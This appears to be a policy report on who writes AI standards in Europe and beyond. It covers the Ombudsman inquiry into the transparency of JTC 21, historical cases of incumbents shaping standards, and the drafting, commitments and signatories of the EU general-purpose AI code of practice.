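In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was drafting EN 18286. After two months without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to make affiliations, minutes and working documents public, to ensure that consultants declared their clients, and to improve the balance of interests.

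The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that JTC 21 would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights. She asked the Commission how many members represented each interest and asked to inspect a list of their names and employers.

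The Commission replied in February 2026. In April Anjinho thanked it for clarifying how it monitors the committee, but thought important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on access to finished standards, and had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require CEN and CENELEC to be more open.

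Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the finished texts and has tried to bring in civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

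The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish that JTC 21's membership is balanced. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and her suggestions to the Commission aren't binding.

### Would conflict-of-interest rules remove the experts?

The complainant proposed that the European Commission introduce rules like those for the expert groups that advise it on policy and new laws. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would bar every company that develops AI systems and deprive the committee of technical expertise it badly needs. It added that companies are the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for companies to help write them.

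ETUC reported that Commission officials at the Copenhagen plenary blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. Banning interested parties would worsen the shortage, because few people know how to test a recruitment tool without having worked for an organization that makes or uses one.

But this is an argument against excluding people, and the complainant mostly wanted disclosure. A consultant whose client sells recruitment software could disclose that and keep the seat. Other members could then take the connection into account, and outsiders could count how many members had such ties. The complainant called the public interest in knowing the experts' affiliations "clear" and "overriding", because the standards have legal effect and bear on fundamental rights. On disclosure, the Commission mainly replied that somebody would first have to assess how it would affect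 CEN and CENELEC's business model, which depends partly on selling standards. That concern is understandable for draft texts, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of employers would reduce sales.

Expertise is also a reason to give more seats to people outside industry. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards organisations seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how much more often a tool rejects disabled applicants than others, but deciding when the difference becomes unlawful discrimination takes legal knowledge. The European Commission maintained that JTC 21 has clearly more experts in law and fundamental rights than committees working on other product laws. Adding lawyers would increase the committees' expertise but not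 their legitimacy, because the lawyers would be unelected, like the other members.

### What a seat costs

Experts or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels. JTC 21 held four-day plenaries in Stavanger in May 2025 and Copenhagen in November. People could join the Stavanger meeting online, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Joining online reduces the cost but not the time. National bodies may also charge membership fees. These costs are trivial for a multinational, but not for a charity with three employees.

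Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In late 2025 the group working on the risk management standard was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on comments. Spending five minutes on each would take 33 hours, and this was one draft among several dozen projects. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job. A member from a non-profit said that getting access to the documents had taken nine months, while some of the other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. EN 18286 took more than three years from request to adoption, so an organisation that could take part for only one year would probably have missed either the early drafting or the final comments.

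Companies sometimes help pay for the meetings too. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted the February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin.

### Grants and posts for the under-represented

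EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in European standardisation on behalf of interests that would otherwise be weakly represented. They can join discussions and comment but cannot vote. The EU pays them grants, which the European Commission reported as yearly averages for all subjects, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
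| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the Inclusiveness Task Group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the Inclusiveness Task Group; active in several working groups |

The Commission found in its evaluation that the grants cover most of these organisations' costs. That is probably true of the work they undertake, but they have to choose that work to fit their budgets. If a full-time expert cost €80,000 a year, placing a half-time expert in each of JTC 21's five working groups would cost ETUC €200,000. That is more than half of its average grant, which also has to pay for its work on machinery, protective equipment and everything else that affects workers. The Commission acknowledged in the same evaluation that long procedures, the cost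 of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills remained obstacles.

Smaller grants go to individuals. The StandICT.eu programme funds experts who need support, and other EU money pays for specialists from universities, small firms and civil society. Some non-profits outside the four also take part. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, do so in their own name. SaferAI, which works on AI risk, has sent people as members of national delegations, which brings them closer to the vote.

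SBS holds the most important post in the table, convenor of Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286 and is responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. Because SBS represents small firms, this counts against the idea that large technology companies control every senior position in JTC 21. But SBS still speaks for businesses, and a small developer of recruitment software may want light duties even more than Microsoft does, because it has fewer people to carry them out. The Commission's list of posts held by consumer and union representatives does not show any of them leading a group that drafts the main standards for the Act.

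The four organisations have no automatic right to take part at the international level. Dornier estimated that following the international committee, SC 42, as well as the European one, JTC 21, would require twice the resources. Many company experts attend both, and several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that colleagues in JTC 21 would mention that they were about to discuss a document in SC 42. Those who could afford only the European meetings had to wait for the result.

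## How do incumbents turn participation into influence?

The number of people a company has on a committee is a poor measure of its influence, because ten people may change nothing while one may write a clause that a whole industry follows. Evidence that a company tried to change something is stronger than evidence that it attended, and evidence that the text or the vote changed as a result is stronger still. Corporate Europe Observatory says that large technology firms are working to keep the AI rules as weak as possible, but its count of members shows only who was there. Proving an effect would require comparing each company's comments with successive drafts, and CEN and CENELEC publish no record that would allow this. There is better evidence from older disputes, partly because some ended in court.

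*From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis by Gornet (2025), is the most detailed account of attempts to influence AI standards. Gornet and a colleague interviewed 16 members of JTC 21 for between half an hour and three hours each, and Gornet also attended meetings. The interviewees included academics, consumer representatives, and employees of small and very large companies. They spoke anonymously, and Gornet suspected that most wanted to promote their own side's position.

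### Supplying the first draft

The person who writes the first draft chooses its structure and terms, and everyone else has to find reasons to change them. *The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) argues that firms gain most when they hear of a proposal early and their country presents a unified position. ISO and IEC accept one position per country. Most European countries have a single national body that collects firms' views, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations and a coordinator, ANSI, with little authority over them. In the book's survey of European and American companies, European firms reported hearing about ISO and IEC work earlier and influencing it more successfully.

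They also surveyed companies about international accounting standards, where the situation was reversed. The United States had one strong national body, while European arrangements were fragmented, and American firms reported the advantage. This makes it unlikely that European firms were simply better at lobbying. But both surveys relied on companies' own accounts of their success, and a company may take credit for a change that would have happened anyway.

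A multinational depends less on its home country's system. An American company with offices in Europe can join European national bodies and share their early access to proposals. Small companies can also get involved early. The head of a small firm told Gornet that getting its vision into standards was "indirect business development", because customers would then find the firm's product described in the document they had to follow. The firm also sold advice on complying with standards it was helping to write.

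### Changing who votes

The best-known attempt to change a committee's membership before a ballot concerned Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office 2007. Microsoft risked losing public contracts because some governments wanted to store documents in an open, standardised format, and ISO had already adopted a rival, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Ecma International, an industry standards body, approved Microsoft's format in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure that gave countries five months to vote on about 6,000 pages.

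The draft turned some of Microsoft's existing practices into rules. For example, it required spreadsheet programs to treat 1900 as a leap year because Microsoft Excel did, although 1900 was not a leap year. Excel had copied the mistake from an older program to stay compatible with it. After objections, the final standard limited this rule to a part on compatibility with older files.

In the months before the first ballot, about ten countries became P-members of JTC 1, the joint committee in charge, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before its decisive meeting. A large majority at the meeting voted yes. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting yes, which Microsoft admitted and called the employee's mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the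 vote because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | At least two-thirds | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against | At most a quarter | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Result | | Rejected | Approved |

Between the two ballots, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with about a thousand distinct comments. They discussed only a fraction and settled most of the rest in a block vote. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval, and ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

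The recruitment is well documented, but its effect on the outcome is less clear. The new P-members weren't enough to win the first ballot, and the Swedish majority had no effect. The format passed because several countries changed their votes, and Ecma had by then accepted many changes to the text. IBM and other rivals had also lobbied hard against it. The case shows that a national committee open to any paying member has little protection against sudden recruitment, and Gornet found that national bodies still accept almost anyone. One JTC 21 expert had brought in about fifteen people.

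### Holding the key post

An American antitrust case shows how committee officers can hurt a competitor without changing the standard. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small rival, Hydrolevel, sold a device with a time delay. One of McDonnell & Miller's executives was vice-chair of the subcommittee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the chair helped draft a letter asking whether the code allowed a delay, and the chair then prepared the society's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

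In JTC 21, editors and convenors can shape a text without a vote, because they direct the rewriting and the meetings. But one of Gornet's interviewees complained that so few people volunteer that those with no background in AI or standards can quickly become editors or convenors. A company may therefore hold an editor's post only because it was the one willing to pay for the work.

Insiders describe similarly small groups in functional safety. In *Standards and Reform*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2015) agreed with a colleague that "small cliques" write many standards like IEC 61508, and added that they sometimes lack the necessary expertise. He had spent a year and a half on an IEC committee writing a standard on root cause analysis, where only one other member knew anything about methods for analysing accidents. He resigned over the committee's procedures, and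 the committee complained that he wasn't a "team player".

Ladkin also blamed outsiders. He had asked about half a dozen recognised experts for two pages each on their methods. Only two replied, and neither sent the two pages, so he wrote the descriptions himself. He thought the standard could have been much better if most of them had helped. His account is good evidence that a few people can write a safety standard with little outside review, but he doesn't say that any company used the lack of review to weaken a standard.

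### Outlasting the volunteers

Gornet's interviewees described how a delegate can stop a standard without voting against it. The delegate can spend three hours on one paragraph, reject each new wording and return to the paragraph at the next meeting, until the other experts give up. One interviewee said that people had left because they thought they couldn't win against large corporations. Someone who follows both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, can have up to 11 hours of meetings a week. For a company's standards officer that is part of the job, but academics do it on top of teaching and research, and some of them feared for their careers.

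Coordinated objections have the same effect. One expert told Gornet that they were presenting their own proposal when seven delegates with the same line manager objected within ten seconds. Two other interviewees said they had seen similar behaviour. Corporate Europe Observatory had already published what seems to be the same story, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence. Nobody named the company or the proposal, so it is impossible to check what was lost.

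Long discussions also have innocent causes. Newcomers reopen questions that the group settled before they arrived, and engineers and lawyers use the same words differently. One interviewee thought that including civil society had slowed JTC 21 down, because its representatives knew less about the technology and defended their interests strongly.

### What commercial stakes do to speed

The economist Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, measured such delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) from 1993 to 2003, as the internet became commercial. He calculated the share of each committee's participants who came from the private sector and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

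The work might have become harder at the same time as more companies joined, so Simcoe used a control group of IETF documents that describe an idea without endorsing it as a standard. These often come from the same committees as standards and go through the same publication process, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. He compared how the time to publication changed for both groups as private participation grew.

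Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard's development. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Proposals from academics and non-profit organisations took three to six months longer still. Simcoe suggests these groups were less able or less willing to make concessions.

His model explains why companies can delay even when all of them want a standard. In simplified form, a company whose design has lost accepts the winner's if:

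L + γb ≥ H

L is what the winning design is worth to the loser, b is what the winner gives up as a concession, γ is the share of b that benefits the loser, and H is what the loser expects from holding out. Suppose a standard based on company A's design is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and continuing to negotiate is worth 6 to each. If concessions work perfectly (γ = 1), A gives up 2, B gets 6, and A keeps 8. If only 40% of a concession reaches B, because a technical compromise spoils A's design without helping B much, A has to give up 5 to bring B to 6. A would then keep only 5, less than the 6 it expects from waiting, so they keep negotiating. Their combined payoff is 12, instead of the 14 they would get if concessions worked perfectly.

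Delay isn't always wasteful, since the technology may improve in the meantime. The study also looked at technical compatibility rather than safety, and it measured only how long agreement took, not who won. But the incentive to delay may be stronger in AI. One of Gornet's interviewees pointed out that phone companies need a common standard because a telephone that can't call other telephones is useless, whereas most AI systems work on their own. An AI company that expects strict rules may do best with no standard. Small companies would then lose most, because they can least afford to prove compliance in other ways.

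### Narrowing the scope and avoiding thresholds

Several of Gornet's interviewees said that when companies can't stop a standard, they try to keep it vague by arguing that the field is too immature for metrics, asking for guidance instead of requirements, and submitting comments that would remove important words. The companies' critics cited ISO/IEC 42001 as their main example. One academic was sure that it contained so little because industry had written most of it.

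Another interviewee replied that the standard leaves performance limits to each company so that it won't become obsolete when the technology changes. This explanation is reasonable, since ISO 9001 took the same approach long before the AI industry existed. Some interviewees from outside industry also preferred process standards, either because the technology wasn't ready for strict limits or because they didn't want a technical committee to decide questions of rights. The interviewees who wanted as much technical detail as possible were computer scientists, mostly from universities. The absence of performance limits is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of corporate influence.

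Definitions can narrow a standard less visibly. If "transparency" means only explaining an AI system's outputs, a company can comply without revealing anything about how it built the system. An academic told Gornet that ISO's vocabulary for AI, which JTC 21 adopted, defines the term this way and that European drafts can't depart from it. But the definition in the published vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, is broader. Under it, a system is transparent if relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about it, and the examples include design choices and datasets. The word "appropriate" still leaves the company considerable freedom.

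Interviewees also complained that ISO defines "performance" merely as a "measurable result". That definition comes from the core text ISO prescribes for all management system standards, so the AI companies didn't need to invent it. Both complaints show why it matters to check a standard's wording before blaming the people who helped draft it.

At least one attempt to block a standard failed. According to an interviewee, industry initially opposed the "AI trustworthiness framework", a single document meant to tie together the AI Act's technical requirements. The Commission supported it, and the work went ahead. Its drafters then settled on "high-level requirements", which introduce good practices but don't specify how high any threshold should be.

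### Accepting software on its service history

A company can also ask a committee to treat what it already sells as good enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports strong industry lobbying to allow safety-critical uses of software that was not developed to a safety standard, if it has run long enough without trouble. This would benefit suppliers of widely used commercial software and manufacturers that could buy it instead of paying for a new program, but it would hurt companies that sell rigorous development and verification. The two engineers who wrote the paper work for such companies, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

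An annex to IEC 61508 gives non-binding guidance on this approach, including the number of failure-free hours that would support each safety integrity level (SIL). The figures below assume 99% confidence and the lowest hourly failure rate in each level's range. The last two columns show how long a supplier would need to accumulate those hours if all its units ran continuously.

| Level | Failure-free hours | With 1,000 units | With 100,000 units |
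|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 4.6 million | 6 months | 2 days |
| SIL 2 | 46 million | 5 years | 19 days |
| SIL 3 | 460 million | 52 years | 6 months |
| SIL 4 | 4.6 billion | 525 years | 5 years |

The arithmetic strongly favours incumbents. A supplier with 100,000 units in use could claim SIL 3 after six months, while a new competitor with 1,000 units of an equally good product would have to wait 50 years.

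But the hours count only if each one is an equally good test, and often they aren't. In one of the paper's examples, a program can't handle 29 February. If 2,000 copies start on 1 March 2016, each runs correctly for 35,040 hours. By the end of 28 February 2020 they have run for a total of 70 million hours, well over the requirement for SIL 2, and the next day they all fail. Running more copies doesn't help, because they all have the same fault and reach the leap day together. Software can also fail when its environment changes. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its engineers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4.

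The engineers conclude that such statistics generally give too optimistic a picture. Ladkin disagrees. He says there is quite a lot of evidence that the statistical model works at lower levels of reliability, though not at the levels that airliners or the higher SILs need. Under either view, service history can help support modest claims if the version and the conditions of use stay the same and users report every failure, but it isn't a general substitute for careful development. A supplier that releases a new version every month would have to start its service history again each time, unless it could show that the change didn't matter.

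The lobbying had at least affected the committees' agenda by 2022. The governing bodies of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had told a joint committee to write guidance on commercial software, open-source software and service history in aircraft. That instruction doesn't show how far the guidance will relax the rules.

### Moving the work to a friendlier body

If one committee is unsympathetic, a company can ask another to do the work. Gornet's interviewees said that some experts who sat on both AI committees told JTC 21 not to start projects on subjects SC 42 was already covering, then pressed it to adopt SC 42's international text unchanged. Consumer groups and trade unions have no automatic place in SC 42, so a text that starts there can be largely finished before they see it.

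Industry associations openly prefer that standards start at the international level. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that this gives European firms a competitive advantage, and that specifications written by the Commission could fragment the market. BusinessEurope (2025), the main European employers' federation, called preserving Europe's ability to adopt global standards its "utmost priority". Following one standard saves money for a company that sells in forty countries and for its customers, so wanting an international standard isn't in itself an attempt to escape European rules.

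The effort only partly succeeded. JTC 21 adopted several ISO and IEC texts, including the vocabulary, but the Commission refused to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that in a January 2025 draft of a revised request, the Commission also told the European bodies to avoid adopting ISO material uncritically where it might conflict with the Act. Moving to a friendlier body works less well when a public authority decides which texts have legal effect.

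### When incumbents want strict rules

Incumbents sometimes want demanding standards, because a rule can be worth its cost to them if it costs competitors more. In 1980 the members of the US National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in their model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel conduit makers, who feared the cheaper product, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, signed up 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found Allied Tube liable under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company had no immunity.

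The steel makers had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes, but an expert panel had recommended approval. The recruitment changed the result, because the 230 recruits far outnumbered the four-vote margin. This is the clearest of these cases, and the incumbents used recruitment to keep a safety standard strict.

The cost of complying with AI standards could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that build AI in Europe, with between 5 and about 4,000 employees. Providers expected to spend around €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put certification alone at more than €200,000, and legal technology firms expected to pay €200,000 to €300,000 a year. A cost of €200,000 is 10% of revenue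 for a start-up with revenue of €2 million, but 0.01% for a company with €2 billion. The larger company would probably spend more on compliance, but it is unlikely to spend a thousand times more.

Implementing a single standard can also take 6 to 12 months, according to *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, and JTC 21 planned about 35 standards. Some established healthcare and legal technology firms thought regulation might increase customers' trust, while newer companies worried more about barriers to innovation. Only a small fraction of the interviewees actively helped write the standards, and several described the discussions as "one-sided".

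These forecasts come from companies with a reason to make regulation look expensive. The researchers have interests too. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also works, and Jäck works for a venture capital firm's policy institute. More importantly, the study shows that compliance burdens small firms more, but not that large firms designed it that way. Any fixed cost burdens small firms more, including the cost of complying with a rule that a consumer group proposed.

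Weaker standards wouldn't necessarily help small firms. An expert from a small company told Gornet that such firms usually prefer to be told exactly what to do. A vague clause may spare a large company a difficult test but force a small one to hire a consultant to interpret it. But another interviewee, from outside industry, warned that precise requirements could kill the industry if they don't fit the technology.

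### Should companies write the contested standards at all?

Companies can cite their funding as well as their expertise and the fact that they must work under the resulting standards. BusinessEurope cites an official estimate that industry finances 93–95% of European standardisation. One industry expert described companies to Gornet as the driving force behind standards, and some critics conceded that large firms' employees know the procedures and get things done. Without industry members, a committee could easily write a test that nobody can carry out.

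Incumbents' knowledge is a reason to listen to them about what is feasible, but it gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. A standard for recruitment tools also affects job applicants, almost none of whom will ever attend a meeting. Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, bases the legitimacy of standards on including all relevant stakeholders and reaching consensus, but acknowledges practical limits (*Generative AI and international standardization*, 2025).

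Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, argue that the present process lacks public scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies shape standards in their own commercial interest (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, 2025). They would leave standards to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI when the main aim is to make products work together or to set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over "common specifications" when a product's makers and the people it affects have directly conflicting interests, or when protecting those people is politically controversial. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly warns that industry's part in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own.

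Yeung and Shaw's distinction works for a plug or a file format, but less well for safety, where minimum levels can be as contested as fundamental rights. The fight over plastic conduit was about fire safety, and it set the makers of one product against both their competitors and builders who wanted cheaper materials. Yeung and Shaw call for further work on the criteria for choosing between the two routes.

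Gornet's interviewees expected the Commission to ask the same JTC 21 experts to write any common specifications. One welcomed this, because the Commission could choose people it trusted and so avoid lobbying. Another objected that this would abandon the consensus procedure that gives a standard its legitimacy. Lobbyists would presumably turn to the Commission and the member states, where large companies also have the most staff. But the Commission could publish the comments on each draft with the names of the organisations that sent them, so outsiders could trace a weakened clause to whoever asked for the change.

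## Who writes the standards for the most capable models?

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC only for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, so JTC 21's standards don't cover the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

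Developers call the most capable models "frontier" models. Governments and companies have written rules for these models in several ways, most of which don't use the consensus procedure.

| Text | Who writes it | Who may comment | Who decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | About 1,000 participants; model providers also had their own workshops | The experts settle the text; the Commission and member states judge whether it is adequate | Signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
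| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST staff | Anyone | NIST | None by itself, but some state laws reward its use |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators | Anyone, through the legislature | Legislature and governor | Binding on large developers |
| Reports of the Frontier Model Forum | An association of developers | Mainly its members | The association | None |
| TC260 standards | A Chinese committee under government supervision | The public, on drafts | Chinese authorities | Mostly voluntary, but regulators use them |
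| INCITS frontier project | Volunteers on a US committee | Any interested party | The committee, by consensus | None yet |

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, and appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal risk management, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

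The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The European Commission's procedure let participants comment at each round of meetings or in writing within two weeks. They had no vote on the result, and sustained opposition from a group of them couldn't stop it, so the code isn't a consensus standard.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
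| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline passes |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |

The code took just over nine months, about a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took from request to adoption. The chairs worked fast because they didn't have to win a ballot, but they had little time to consider objections. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published the second five weeks after the first, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs acknowledged in their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the short interval had led them to concentrate on clarifications and essential details.

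The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final code has 10. The chairs may just have merged some commitments, but the law firm Paul, Weiss found in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final version gave less detail on what a company's risk framework should contain and put more weight on general principles.

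### Did model providers have privileged access?

Before the final version came out, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, accused the AI Office of favouring large technology companies. Providers of general-purpose models met the chairs in dedicated workshops. Fifteen US companies were reportedly invited, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations were limited to crowded online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions through an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to a participant from Article 19, which campaigns for free expression.

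The European Commission didn't answer the two groups' questions before they published. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), it had already explained that providers should have the chance to discuss the code directly with the chairs because the code is mainly addressed to them. It promised to give all participants high-level minutes of the workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

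Google was right about the headcount, but the text wasn't decided by vote, so an hour with the people writing it gave more influence than having many allies in a muted audience. The first provider workshop also took place three weeks before the first draft appeared. Other participants could influence that draft through a written consultation, but they couldn't answer the chairs' questions in a small meeting.

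The investigation also found a company request followed by a matching change in the text, which nobody has found for JTC 21. The second draft required providers to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft argued in identical words, in papers sent to member states, that this should be optional, and in the third draft it became optional. A duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets likewise became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about them.

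This is good evidence of coordinated lobbying and suggests that it worked, but it isn't conclusive, because the chairs had a legal reason to make the first change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can also discriminate. The final code still requires providers to look for risks to fundamental rights when they list possible systemic risks. The only four risks they must always include are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

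Companies also pushed back against external testing, according to a non-profit representative quoted in the investigation. But the final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Models that are about as safe as one already assessed are exempt.

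### What Commitment 8 asks for

Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk across their organisations. The code distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement presumed to satisfy the measure.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products |
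| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Giving assurance that it is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

Even if a developer fills all these posts with able people, Commitment 8 doesn't let the chief risk officer veto the release of a model that the officer considers too dangerous. The decision depends on another part of the code, which forbids the company to proceed if the risks are unacceptable under criteria that the company itself has written. Separating the roles could still make a bad decision harder to take, since someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch is more likely to object, but it doesn't limit the harm that a bad decision could cause.

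Signatories must also give these people appropriate money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One suggested indicator is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. An outsider could measure this, but the survey is only an example and has no pass mark.

Companies evidently needed help applying this commitment. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret it. The study analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure, compares the measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. As with EN 18286, auditors will find it easier to agree on whether the right posts exist than on whether the people in them have any influence.

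The chapter sets exact numbers for reporting and records, but a signatory's estimate of the risk itself can be a word such as "moderate". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must also give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test and keep incident records for five years.

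### Who signed, and what signing achieves

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way. Signing doesn't give a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards provide.

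Most signatories may never need the safety chapter, which its chairs wrote assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold so that the duties would still apply only to the most advanced models.

The AI Office still has to check whether signatories do what they report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three research and policy groups, members of the European Parliament, and scientists. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and computing use. By then the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

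### Guidance and law in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the EU code. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets policies and roles (Govern), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm (Map), tests it (Measure), and decides which risks to deal with first (Manage). *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026) presents the framework as a way to catch risks before release. A 2024 supplement adds suggestions for generative AI. Both documents are voluntary, and neither specifies a level of safety. But Texas lets some companies that substantially follow the supplement use this as part of their defence against a claim under its AI law.

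In 2025 NIST began an experiment called "zero drafts". Its staff collect views from anyone interested and write a preliminary text, then offer it to a consensus standards body, which can change it. The first topics included testing and the documentation of models and datasets. The process gives people who can't spend years in committee meetings a chance to influence the first draft, and it also gives companies another place to lobby.

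NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works more directly on frontier models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also publishes voluntary guidance on testing, and in early 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI can't block a release or order a company to submit a model for testing.

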